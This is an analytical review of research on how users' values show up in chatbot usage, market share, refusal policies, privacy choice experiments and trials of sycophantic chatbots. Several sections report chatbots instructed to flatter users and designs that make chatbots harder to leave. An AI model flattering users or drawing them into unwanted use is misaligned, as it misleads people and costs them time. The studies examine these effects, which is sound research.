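- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
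- *q* is the chance, after each exchange, that the user still has something to gain from another.
- *p* is the chance, after each exchange, that impulse carries the user into another one regardless.

A visit then has two parts. The useful part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) exchanges on average, and each is worth *v* − *W*. After that, the user stays only as long as impulse lasts, which is *p*/(1 − *p*) exchanges on average, and each costs *W*. Adding the parts gives

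average length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the average value would be negative, the deliberate self decides not to visit at all. The table shows an example with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Version of the chatbot | *q* | *p* | Average length | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Useful for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
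| Somewhat hard to leave | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Very hard to leave | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | No visits | 0 |

A company that sees only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the fifth. In both, the average visit has doubled to ten exchanges, but one version is worth twice as much to the user as the original and the other is worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company can change only *p*, the longest visits always come at the point where the user gains nothing. Going past that point makes the user quit abruptly, which would puzzle a company that had seen engagement rise with every change. This can happen even if the company sincerely wants to help users but assumes that longer visits mean happier ones.

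But traits that prolong a visit can also benefit users. In another of their examples, a change that makes content harder to leave also makes each item more valuable, and the user benefits up to a point. A chatbot's warmth could have both effects if it encouraged people to finish a difficult task but also drew them into chatting afterwards.

The model gives some support to OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent. In it, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so someone who keeps returning must expect to gain something. But the gain may be tiny. The user in the table returns to a chatbot worth 2 as reliably as to one worth 5, so a company could make its chatbot much worse for people without losing any visits. People also open apps out of habit, and addiction can change how much they gain from later use, which the model leaves out. The growing attachment in the trial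 by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a chatbot could create some of the demand that brings people back.

Users may also change their behaviour to influence what they are shown. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while working but listens for longer when the app plays something more distracting. To steer the app towards calm music, they have to use it less than they otherwise would. A drop in visits could therefore come from someone who still values the service and wants it to improve.

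Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still using GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. Newer models were available, so a lack of alternatives can't explain their loyalty. They complained that they didn't connect with GPT-5.2 in the same way, partly because it discouraged the close relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. Their continued use and their complaints are much clearer evidence of a preference about how a model behaves than an ordinary return visit is, but they don't show whether the relationships were good for these users. Researchers could have paid a random half of a group of volunteers to go without the model for two months, then compared the two halves' well-being and asked those without it whether they wanted it back. A shorter break might mostly measure how much they missed it.

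## What does market share show about users' values?

Market share shows how a chatbot does against its rivals, rather than whether people keep using it. If one chatbot flatters its users and another is blunt, their shares don't reliably show which approach people prefer, because people have to take a chatbot as a whole. They can't combine one product's candour with another's price, voice mode and memory of past conversations. Many also use whatever came with their phone or job.

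### One choice, many reasons

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Zou works for Profound, which tracks how brands appear in AI answers. She recruited participants from an online panel and weighted the results to match the age and education of AI users. A person's main chatbot is the one they use for most of their tasks.

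| Chatbot | Had heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99% | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini | 96% | 77% | 25% |
| Claude | 79% | 34% | 7% |
| Copilot | 79% | 35% | 4% |

Economists often analyse shares with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two options:

share of a chatbot = e^(its utility) / sum of e^(utility) over all chatbots

The logarithm of the ratio between two shares then equals the difference in average utility. ChatGPT's share is 8.3 times Claude's, so the difference is 2.12. Capability, price, default placement, habit and values all contribute to that one number, as in the arena example with three unknowns. Comparing more products helps only a little, because the survey's eight products give seven independent differences. A regression with seven attributes could fit them perfectly, whatever people's real reasons were.

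The formula also assumes that everyone considers every option, but a fifth of these users had never heard of Claude. ChatGPT had 2.5 times as many users as Claude, and a ChatGPT user was 3.3 times as likely to make ChatGPT their main chatbot as a Claude user was to make Claude theirs. Behavior that people discover only by using a chatbot mostly affects the second ratio, which also depends on price and habit. Some users don't choose their chatbot at all, since employers or schools provide 72% of paid Copilot plans and 21% of paid ChatGPT plans.

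Shares for particular tasks are more informative. Claude was the main chatbot for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39% and well ahead of Gemini's 15%. If people chose Claude mainly for its values, its share should be at least as high in companionship, where a chatbot's manner matters more, but it was clearly lower. Claude's strength in coding probably has more to do with its capability or the tools programmers use than with its values. Values could still play some part, since programmers have good reason to want an agent that admits when it hasn't tested its work.

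About 43% of users mainly used different chatbots for different kinds of task. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes and Claude for a frank opinion of a business plan counts as a ChatGPT user if recipes come up more often. The overall share then leaves out their choice of Claude, the one choice that their values may have decided.

### Trusting one chatbot and using another

Zou also asked people to rank the providers by trust. Among those who ranked both providers in a pair, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, 66% put Claude above Gemini, and 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini. This is almost the reverse of their order by market share.

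Only 592 people ranked both Claude and ChatGPT. If 59% of them put Claude higher, that is about 17% of the whole sample, but 7% used Claude as their main chatbot. So roughly 10% of users or more trusted Claude more than ChatGPT but mainly used another chatbot. These answers can be consistent, because trust matters little when someone wants a recipe, and switching is a nuisance. The question was also about the provider, and people can trust a company with their data without thinking that its chatbot gives honest advice.

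The 592 respondents may not be typical, though, because the survey seems to have recorded each person's three most trusted providers. If so, the comparison excludes anyone who listed ChatGPT but not Claude, even though that choice suggests they trust ChatGPT more.

Zou argues that trust in the smaller products comes from using them. Among Claude's users, 76% placed it among their three most trusted products, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. The figures for ChatGPT were 78% and 54%. The two products' users trusted them about equally, so Claude's larger gap comes almost entirely from lower trust among non-users. Zou acknowledges that the survey can't show that use creates trust, because people who already trust a product may be more likely to try it.

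### Choosing without knowing

People can choose a chatbot for its conduct only if they know about that conduct, and many don't know how their chatbot's maker handles privacy. More than 80% of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their own assistant's maker trained models on those conversations.

Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had used, such as temporary chats or deleting their history. Other things equal, people who knew the training policy had used 0.34 more measures than people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves mainly because they lack information, not because they don't care.

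The comparison slightly understates the importance of concern. Going from the lowest level of concern to the highest would add 0.67 measures, about twice the difference associated with knowledge, but concern can't explain much of the variation between people because four fifths of them are already near the top of the scale. Some people may also have learned the policy while looking for the setting to turn training off.

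Market share is poor evidence about privacy preferences because many users don't know their chatbot's training policy, and they can't meaningfully accept a policy they don't know about. People probably know even less about how often a chatbot flatters users or refuses requests compared with its rivals, since they would have to ask several chatbots the same questions to find out.

### Prices and attributes

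Economists have several ways to estimate how much each part of a bundle matters. One is hedonic regression, which relates the prices of many products to their attributes. With data on enough house sales, for example, it can estimate how much more people pay for a third bedroom.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 152 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay for access to models from many companies. One extra point on an index of benchmark scores was associated with a 3.9% higher price. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score. Yet open models made up only about 25% of usage on OpenRouter at the start of 2025. Their share reached 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

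Buyers of closed models were evidently paying for something that the index doesn't measure. Demirer and colleagues suggest that it could be extra capability, reputation, privacy or customer support. Buyers could also be paying for a closed model's values, but the price gap doesn't measure how much they care about any of these, because it also depends on competition between sellers. Many companies can host the same open model and undercut each other, while a closed model's maker controls its price. If closed models also refuse more requests, a regression that included refusals could make buyers appear willing to pay for strictness when the higher prices were due to the makers' pricing power.

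Hedonic regression is even less useful for consumer chatbots, because most people use the free versions. A second method, the discrete-choice demand model, doesn't need prices. It estimates how each attribute changes the chance that someone chooses a product, then predicts market shares for a given set of products.

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, built such a model from English-language LMArena votes cast in 2024 and 2025. He estimated how voters responded to benchmark scores, readability, tone and formatting, and let these tastes vary between people and prompts. To predict product choices from these votes, he assumed that users know roughly what kind of answers each LLM gives, and calculated which LLM would suit them best across the mix of topics people bring to ChatGPT. In one version users choose an LLM for each prompt, and in the other they commit to a single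 company.

By this estimate, the average benefit to users rose between July 2024 and July 2025 by 38%, assuming they chose afresh each time, or by 54%, assuming they committed to one company. Under both assumptions, more intelligent models accounted for about 60% of the gain, and changes in length, formatting and tone accounted for the rest. Zou's results suggest that actual behavior falls between the two assumptions, since some people divide their tasks between chatbots and others don't.

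The attributes closest to values were two aspects of tone. Voters disliked negative answers, and they disliked tentative answers more than assertive ones. But the regression didn't include refusing or taking sides, so any effect these had on votes was included in each model's general quality rating. People's tastes varied more for tone and formatting than for capability. Caoui notes that the votes don't reflect switching costs, brand or links with other products, such as Gemini's place in Google's search engine and email. His model can estimate which answers people would choose, but it doesn't explain why so many use ChatGPT.

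### What moves usage

Natural experiments come closer to isolating a cause. When one attribute of a product changes and the rest stay the same, that attribute probably caused any change in usage.

The effect of price is the easiest to isolate, because several companies on OpenRouter sell the same open model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues compared usage across these companies on the same day, adjusting for lasting differences between them, and found that a 1% higher price was associated with about 1.1% less usage. A simple comparison across different models gave only 0.55%, because better models cost more and also attract more users. *State of AI* (2026), a report on OpenRouter usage, interprets the weak link between price and usage as a sign that many users will pay more for quality or stability. Its comparison probably has the same problem, so some of that weakness may come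 from differences in model quality.

Even the cleaner estimate partly reflects OpenRouter's software, which often picks the seller for the user. The method also can't be extended to values, because it depends on the model, and therefore its values, being the same whoever sells it.

To learn about users' values from market share, researchers need to see how usage responds when the models change. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) examined usage on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but usage of rival models barely changed. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, its usage rose sharply with no visible drop for other models, so it seems to have created new demand. Usage of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly, and no other model clearly lost usage.

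Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more than twice as much per word of input and scored 60% on a coding benchmark where Gemini scored 73%. Fradkin suggests that users may have liked Claude's "vibes", trusted the brand, or used coding tools that worked better with it. A preference for Claude's values would produce the same pattern, so market share alone can't show which explanation is right.

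Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern when Claude 4 succeeded Claude 3.7, in a larger study that replaced Fradkin's. They also found that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week of its release in August 2025, after xAI made deals with coding apps and subsidised the price. The ten most used models in December 2025 had all come out since February. In a 2026 version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis also report frequent turnover among the leading models and companies. New releases, discounts and partnerships can therefore change usage a great deal while users' values stay the same.

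OpenRouter's figures also differ from consumer market shares in two ways. They are based on the amount of text that models process, so one coding agent working all night can outweigh thousands of short conversations. And an app's developer often chooses the model, so the app's users may not know which one they are using.

### Refusals and market share

Chatbots differ enough in how often they refuse that researchers can estimate how refusals affect demand. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, did this using LMArena votes. Their model links whether a user writes a safe or a risky prompt to which chatbot the user then prefers, given that either might refuse. They estimated users' taste for risky prompts and the quality of each chatbot's answers, then used these estimates to calculate how market shares would change under other refusal policies.

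A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that for a risky prompt

expected utility = answer quality − (refusal rate × cost of a refusal)

A proprietary chatbot, P, has an answer quality of 1.5, and an open one, O, has 0.5. A refusal lowers the user's utility by 3. If P refuses half of risky prompts, its expected utility on them is 1.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. If O refuses a tenth of them, its expected utility is 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2, so O is slightly more attractive for risky prompts despite its worse answers. Neither refuses safe prompts, so P keeps its full advantage on those. The table assumes that a fifth of all prompts are risky.

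| Refusals of risky prompts | P's share of safe prompts | P's share of risky prompts | P's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| P refuses 50%, O refuses 10% | 73% | 45% | 67% |
| Both refuse 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Both refuse 10% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

P gains from a common policy, strict or lenient, because O loses its only advantage. The full model also accounts for people writing fewer risky prompts when they expect refusals, which the table omits.

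Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but also refused more often. These refusals let weaker open models compete for risky prompts, which made the market less concentrated. Requiring every model to follow the same refusal policy could therefore increase concentration in favour of the proprietary models. A regulator might have to accept a more concentrated market in exchange for more safety, and the researchers use their economic model to identify the policies with the best available trade-offs between the two.

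These results depend on people voting for the same models they would choose as products, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that arena voters can't judge a model by its reputation. They also see both answers for free. In ordinary use, someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request or give up without learning that a rival would have answered. Votes therefore probably exaggerate how much business a company loses when its model refuses. Pasch found that ethical refusals hardly ever beat ordinary answers in the arena, but in Kireyev's later study of conversations, refusals clearly reduced further messages for only about half of the models he could measure precisely.

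P's share also depends on how many prompts are risky. If only 5% of prompts in the example were risky, P's share under the original policies would be 72%, and a shared policy would raise it by about one percentage point instead of six. People may well try more risky prompts on a free, anonymous testing site than on the chatbot they use for work.

Even if the predicted shares were right, they would show that users want answers, not that users believe chatbots should refuse less. The same is true of votes.

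Other researchers disagree about whether competition rewards safety. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), a purely mathematical study, reaches a conclusion similar to Kireyev and Vitorino's. In its model, small companies can commit more safety violations than large ones without losing their reputation, which helps them enter the market but leads to a race to the bottom on safety. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), a legal article, argues that companies gain market share by making their chatbots less risky and improving their answers. Both could be right about different harms, because users have much more reason to leave a chatbot that misinforms them than one that gives them something dangerous they asked for.

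### When a controversy moves users

A public controversy can also act as a natural experiment. If a chatbot's market share drops within days of a news story, its capability, price and place on people's phones have probably not changed, so they are unlikely to explain the timing. Such a drop is better evidence of users' values than the level of the share, which reflects years of habit.

The inference requires that nothing else happened that week, such as a rival's release or a discount. A comparison group helps check this. Suppose use of the chatbot falls by 10% in countries where the story was prominent and by 4% in similar countries where it got little coverage. If the two groups had been following the same trend, the story probably accounts for about six points of the drop.

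Even if users left a chatbot after a controversy, that would not show which values they were reacting to. A controversy is often about the company, such as its politics or customers, while the chatbot answers exactly as before. Users who leave may be objecting to the company, following their friends, or trying a rival they had only just heard of. Their leaving is more relevant to model values if the controversy is about the chatbot's own conduct, but even then they may be reacting to the coverage and not to anything they noticed themselves. Researchers could ask people who cancelled what they had seen, and compare them with people who used the chatbot just as much and stayed.

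The size of the shift is also easy to misread. On Zou's figures, if one in twenty of ChatGPT's main users switched to Claude, Claude's share would rise from 7% to nearly 10%. A journalist could accurately report a jump of about 40%, although 95% of ChatGPT's main users had stayed. Staying wouldn't show that those users didn't care, either. Some would have objected just as strongly but had a subscription through work or no good alternative, and others might have approved of whatever caused the controversy. If new users who approve replace the ones who leave, the share may not change, even though many people chose based on their values.

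## Can choice experiments put a weight on values?

Choice experiments avoid the bundling that makes market shares hard to interpret, because they use invented products. Researchers describe two hypothetical chatbots whose features vary at random, ask people which they would choose, and repeat this many times. They can then estimate how much each feature matters to people, and even put a price on it. So far they have mostly done this for privacy policies and broad ethical principles, and hardly at all for how a model behaves.

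### How the method works

The features that vary are called attributes, and the options for each one are its levels. One attribute of a chatbot might be frankness, with the levels "points out weaknesses in your work" and "mentions weaknesses only if you ask". Another might be a monthly price of $10, $20 or $30. A complete description, such as a frank chatbot for $20, is a profile. Five attributes with three levels each make 243 profiles, so each participant sees only a selection. Brauner (2026) presents free software for these surveys in *From Prompts to Preferences* and limits them to six attributes, because people tire when they consider more.

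The computer varies frankness and price independently, so frank and gentle chatbots cost the same on average. If people choose the frank ones more often, the reason must be the frankness or something people infer from it.

Researchers usually analyse the choices with a conditional logit, which applies the idea behind the Bradley-Terry model to attributes instead of competitors. The predictable part of a profile's utility is

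V = β₁ × attribute 1 + β₂ × attribute 2 + … + β(price) × price

The market-share formula then gives the chance that someone chooses a profile as e^V for that profile divided by the sum of e^V over all the profiles offered.

The βs are the weights, and a computer finds the values that best fit people's choices. Suppose frankness turns out to have a weight of 0.4 and each extra dollar a month a weight of −0.08. For two chatbots that are otherwise the same, the formula then gives these results:

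| Extra monthly price of the frank chatbot | Share who choose it |
|---|---|
| $0 | 60% |
| $5 | 50% |
| $10 | 40% |
| $20 | 23% |

At an extra $5, people split evenly, so the price exactly offsets the appeal of frankness. This is the willingness to pay, and it comes straight from the weights:

willingness to pay = −(attribute's coefficient / price coefficient) = 0.4 / 0.08 = $5

Political scientists often report the average marginal component effect (AMCE) instead. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, define it as the average change in a profile's chance of winning when one level of an attribute replaces another:

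AMCE = average of [P(chosen if frank) − P(chosen if gentle)]

The average covers every combination of the other attributes, weighted by how often each appears in the experiment, so it depends on what else the researchers vary. If half of the chatbots in the example are frank and the prices are $10, $20 and $30, the AMCE of frankness is 8.3 percentage points. If the prices are $0, $50 and $100, it falls to 3.6 points, because price now determines most choices. The people and their tastes are the same in both cases, and their willingness to pay is still $5.

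### A price for privacy policies

Zou's survey of American AI users also included a choice experiment. Each person chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans and could decline both. Each choice concerned a kind of task the person already used AI for. The plans varied in price and in three policies: whether people at the company review conversations, whether the company trains models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content.

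| Feature of the plan | Worth per month | Effect on the chance of choosing it | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | +11.6 points | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points | 16% |
| Price | | −1 point per dollar | 38% |

People would pay nearly four times as much to keep human reviewers out of their conversations as to keep the conversations out of training data, although public debate has concentrated on training. They also seem to have thought about their choices. They valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for the least sensitive tasks and $15.24 for the most sensitive, and avoiding training at $2.42 and $4.35 respectively. The value of avoiding sponsored answers hardly changed, which makes sense because adverts are about as annoying whether someone wants a recipe or medical information.

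The ranking of the three policies is more believable than the dollar amounts. Participants didn't have to pay, and Zou describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices. The estimates also exclude all choices where participants took neither plan. People who would never pay for a chatbot therefore have little effect on the estimates, and the average user would probably pay less than these figures suggest. Only 18% of participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection, though that may partly reflect what companies offer.

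Price was the main reason people gave most often, but the three policies together accounted for about 61% of choices. Like the AMCE, these shares depend on the experiment's design. If the plans had differed more in price, more people would have given price as their main reason.

None of this measures a preference about model values. A company could stop its staff from reading conversations without changing any of the chatbot's answers. Sponsored answers come closest to involving the model's values, since a model that recommends a hotel because the hotel paid is arguably less honest with its users.

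A larger experiment also has no attribute describing how the assistant behaves. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists publish their plans in advance, about 5,000 American adults would each make ten choices between ChatGPT, Gemini and, for half the participants, a government-backed assistant. The options vary in provider, price, usage limits and a performance score from 60 to 90, so the experiment could put a dollar value on capability.

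### Eleven principles in four countries

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, came closer to measuring values. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that followed different ethical principles. The 11 principles came from a review of 84 published ethics frameworks. Each participant imagined a medical diagnosis, a bank loan application or a university course, then chose between two systems 11 times, with each system described by four principles drawn at random. The descriptions were short phrases with icons, such as "designed to be fair in operation".

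Privacy had the largest weight at 0.226, followed by justice and fairness at 0.176 and transparency at 0.155. Sustainability and solidarity came last. These weights are small. If two systems differed only in that one listed privacy and the other solidarity, about 56% of people would choose the one with privacy. Knowing the principles hardly helped to predict choices. The predictions scored 0.027 on a scale where 0 is no better than tossing a coin.

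The averages are low partly because people differ so much. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their patterns of choice. The last column below shows the same comparison with solidarity for each group's favourite principle.

| Group | Share of participants | Favourite principle | Would choose it over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely indifferent | 47% | Responsibility | 52% |
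| Moderate on most principles | 32% | Justice and fairness | 64% |
| Privacy first | 13% | Privacy | 83% |
| Safety first | 8% | Avoiding harm | 89% |

A single overall weight would describe any of these groups poorly. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the indifferent group trusts institutions to oversee AI, since responsibility was the only principle with a detectable weight for its members. But people clicking through the survey to collect their payment would give almost the same pattern of answers, and the survey checked attention only at the start.

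Carelessness could also explain some of the differences between countries. A logit measures tastes relative to noise, so if half of a group answers at random, all its weights shrink. Privacy had a weight of 0.372 in Australia, 0.229 in Germany and 0.076 in China, and the weights for avoiding harm were 0.361, 0.196 and 0.039. American participants were close to the average, except that they put more weight on trust. The Chinese participants came from a different survey panel, and more of them fell into the indifferent group. But noise alone should leave the order of the principles roughly unchanged, and in China privacy dropped from first place to fifth, behind fairness, transparency, responsibility and trust, so at least part of the difference is probably real. The systems had no prices, so the study couldn't estimate willingness to pay, which would have been easier to compare between countries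 because dividing one coefficient by another cancels out the noise.

The weights also depended on the setting. Avoiding harm gained 0.150 in the medical setting, about double its average weight, and lost 0.093 in the financial one. Fairness became the most valued principle for loan applications, but fairness, transparency and avoiding harm all lost weight in education. If even these broad principles matter so differently for a diagnosis and a loan, the weight users put on frankness probably also differs between a question about a medical symptom and a first attempt at a poem.

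Most people approve of every principle on the list, which also limits what the experiment can show about conduct people disagree about. Two people can both choose the "fair" system and disagree about what it should do. Participants also never had to accept a definite loss in one principle for a gain in another, because a system whose profile leaves out fairness or safety isn't necessarily unfair or unsafe. Stated priorities about chatbots have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues found that how well those priorities match people's ratings depends on how researchers measure each attribute.

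### Frankness against capability

No published experiment seems to test how users trade off a chatbot's refusals or political neutrality against its price. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) comes closest, with an experiment that varied flattery and the underlying model at the same time.

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest savings or what tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning. For about two thirds of the decisions, they then talked to a chatbot for around three minutes. The researchers randomly chose GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, and separately gave it either ordinary instructions or extra ones to help participants feel confident in their leaning. With ordinary instructions, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an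 argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and the extra instructions widened that gap to 59 points.

Participants didn't know which version they had. After each decision, they rated the conversation from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect.

| Change | Usefulness | Enjoyment | Wanted the same chatbot again |
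|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sycophancy | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.6 points |

This allows the same calculation as willingness to pay, but in units of model quality instead of dollars. The drop from extra sycophancy, 1.5 points, was about a quarter the size of the gain from the newer model. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the drop runs from about zero to three points, so the true ratio could be anywhere from zero to a little over half. The two models also differ in style and manner, so the unit doesn't measure capability alone.

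Even with ordinary instructions, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, so the experiment compares an ordinary amount of flattery with a larger amount. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found roughly the amount users like.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that most participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot to less sycophantic alternatives. In the last of their five studies, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. 54.6% said they would most want to continue talking to the affirming version. Because this was a majority, that version would also have beaten either of the others head to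 head, as long as people kept to their first choices.

People who chose the flattering version were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often called its advice the most objective. Many people in this study apparently wanted something other than good advice from the conversation, so they didn't necessarily mistake flattery for quality.

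The two experiments are compatible if people like some affirmation but not an unlimited amount. The subject probably matters too, since feeling understood is worth more when the problem is a failing friendship than when it is a tax bill. A weight on frankness applies only to the change the researchers tested, because people reacted one way to going from an ordinary chatbot to a more flattering one and the opposite way to going from a neutral chatbot to an affirming one.

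### Where the weights can go wrong

In a hypothetical choice, people can overstate what they would pay because they won't have to spend the money. One remedy is an auction named after the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. Each person states the most they would pay, and then a computer draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the person buys at the price drawn. People do best by bidding exactly what the product is worth to them, because a higher bid could make them overpay and a lower one could make them miss a price they would have accepted.

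In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues ran a hypothetical version of this auction after the conversations. Participants bid between $0 and $10 for a week's subscription to each of the four models. Compared with the ordinary model, they bid $0.43 more for the one adjusted for each person, $0.33 more for the one trained on everyone's ratings, and $0.22 less for the one given a description of the participant. In 72% of cases, the model with the highest bid also had the highest rating. Participants were bidding on all of a model's traits together, and the trained models were also more long-winded, more specific and more sycophantic.

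Making the stakes real is hard. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) gave participants a $15 bonus to bid with for the AI model whose writing they preferred, but still describes the bids as hypothetical or only weakly tied to real money. In the sycophancy experiment, any one choice was very unlikely to count.

People may also choose what sounds admirable. A choice experiment gives some protection, because several attributes differ at once and nobody has to admit which one decided their choice. The results of Carroll and colleagues are mildly reassuring, since sustainability sounds admirable but ranked next to last. But "tells you the truth even when it hurts" is flattering to agree with, and people may choose it more readily on a form than in a conversation about their own marriage.

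The attribute named on the form may also differ from what people experience. In the advice experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants judged sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots to be equally objective. Someone could therefore choose "frank" in a survey and later choose the flattering chatbot, believing both times that they had chosen frankness. Brauner points out that the usual tables of attributes also encourage people to judge each row separately and ignore some rows.

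Brauner's software instead has a language model turn each profile into a few sentences of text, and researchers can use an attribute to change how the text is written without naming it. To study a chatbot's values this way, researchers could show participants sample answers, such as each chatbot's answer to a question about immigration, instead of the label "political neutrality: yes". This brings back some of the problems of arena votes, because the answers may also differ in length, layout and quality. But researchers can check for those differences and rewrite the answers before participants see them, which an arena cannot do.

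The choice of levels is harder to fix. Zheng and colleagues' participants considered separately whether chatbots should refuse requests that involve offensive language, danger, private information or falsehoods. Researchers can infer almost nothing about the weight of "refuses anything controversial" from the weight of "refuses dangerous requests". They also can't say that people care more about refusals than about frankness unless the changes they compare are in some sense equally large, and neither has a natural unit. The safest approach is to report the weight of a specific change, such as declining to write an insulting limerick instead of writing it, and to test several changes of different sizes.

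### Simulated respondents

Choice experiments need many participants, so researchers have tried replacing the participants with language models playing their part. Hung and colleagues tested this on 13 experiments from six published studies of political questions such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. They gave each of five models a real participant's demographic details and the profiles that person had seen.

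In simulations of all 13 experiments, all five models chose each attribute level about as often overall as people did, which was the easiest test. They usually got the direction of an effect right but often got its size wrong. Typical errors were above five percentage points, which is about the size of a typical effect in such experiments. No model came close to predicting individual participants' choices. Switching models often changed the results by more than sampling error would.

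The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were well behind the best available in 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the six studies were already published and widely cited, so the models may have seen the findings during training. Hung and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit on how well these models simulate people.

Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-4o played each PRISM-X participant. In one version, it read the person's real conversations and ranked the four models. The models' overall popularity in the simulation correlated at 0.99 with the human results, although the simulation swapped the top two models, which were close. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite only 40% of the time. Random guessing would get 25%, and people's own ratings and rankings agreed 69% of the time. When GPT-4o also held the conversations in the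 person's place, its accuracy fell to 32%.

Simulations may be good enough for finding confusing questions before a survey goes out. They are a poor basis for estimating willingness to pay, which depends on the exact sizes of two effects. They seem especially doubtful for questions about model values, because the simulated respondent is itself a chatbot whose developer trained it to handle refusals, flattery and politics in a particular way.

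### Trying the values before choosing

A choice experiment varies attributes separately, but participants usually only see descriptions of them. In an arena, people experience the actual answers, but the attributes vary together. An experiment could do both by randomly varying one model's values, letting people use it without labels, and then giving them a real choice.

The researchers would start with a single base model and write instructions for a few settings. The answers people give in their own words are a reasonable guide to which settings to include. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, far more than for anything else, and 18% objected to a model that influences users' opinions, which included being biased. Three settings might be enough:

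| Setting | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Frankness | Raises serious problems with a user's plan unasked | Raises them only if asked |
| Politics | Sets out the main positions | Also says which position it finds stronger |
| Borderline requests | Declines and gives a reason | Helps and adds a caution |

These make eight versions. Before anyone used them, the researchers would need to check that the instructions changed what they were meant to change and little else. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) ran a similar check. It gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, from objective to strongly sycophantic, and tested each on published benchmarks before participants used the model to discuss opinions and get help with writing. To keep length equal, the software could generate several answers and show the one closest to a target length.

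Answer quality is harder to hold fixed. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes chatbots that leaned left or right, and most people recognised the lean. But each chatbot could use only certain websites, and its accuracy depended partly on which ones, so changing the lean could also change the accuracy. Instructions that alter only how the model presents the same facts would reduce this risk. The problem can't be removed for refusals, because refusing also withholds help, so the weight on that setting would reflect both the principle and the lost help.

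Each participant would use one version for two weeks and another for the next two, in random order and without knowing how they differed. A few minutes would be too short to capture how reactions change. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, people gradually tired of the warm versions, while in a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. Those users were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used a neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The settings should therefore stay within the range of chatbots already on the market.

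At the end, participants would decide whether to keep the second version for another month or switch back to the first. The researchers would randomly attach a payment of, say, $0, $4 or $8 to one version, and everyone would get the version they chose, along with any payment attached to it. If people split evenly between a frank version and a gentle one that comes with $4, frankness is worth $4 a month to them. A conditional logit would estimate this for all three settings at once. Using a weaker base model for some versions would also show how much capability people would give up for a value, though it would make quality harder to control.

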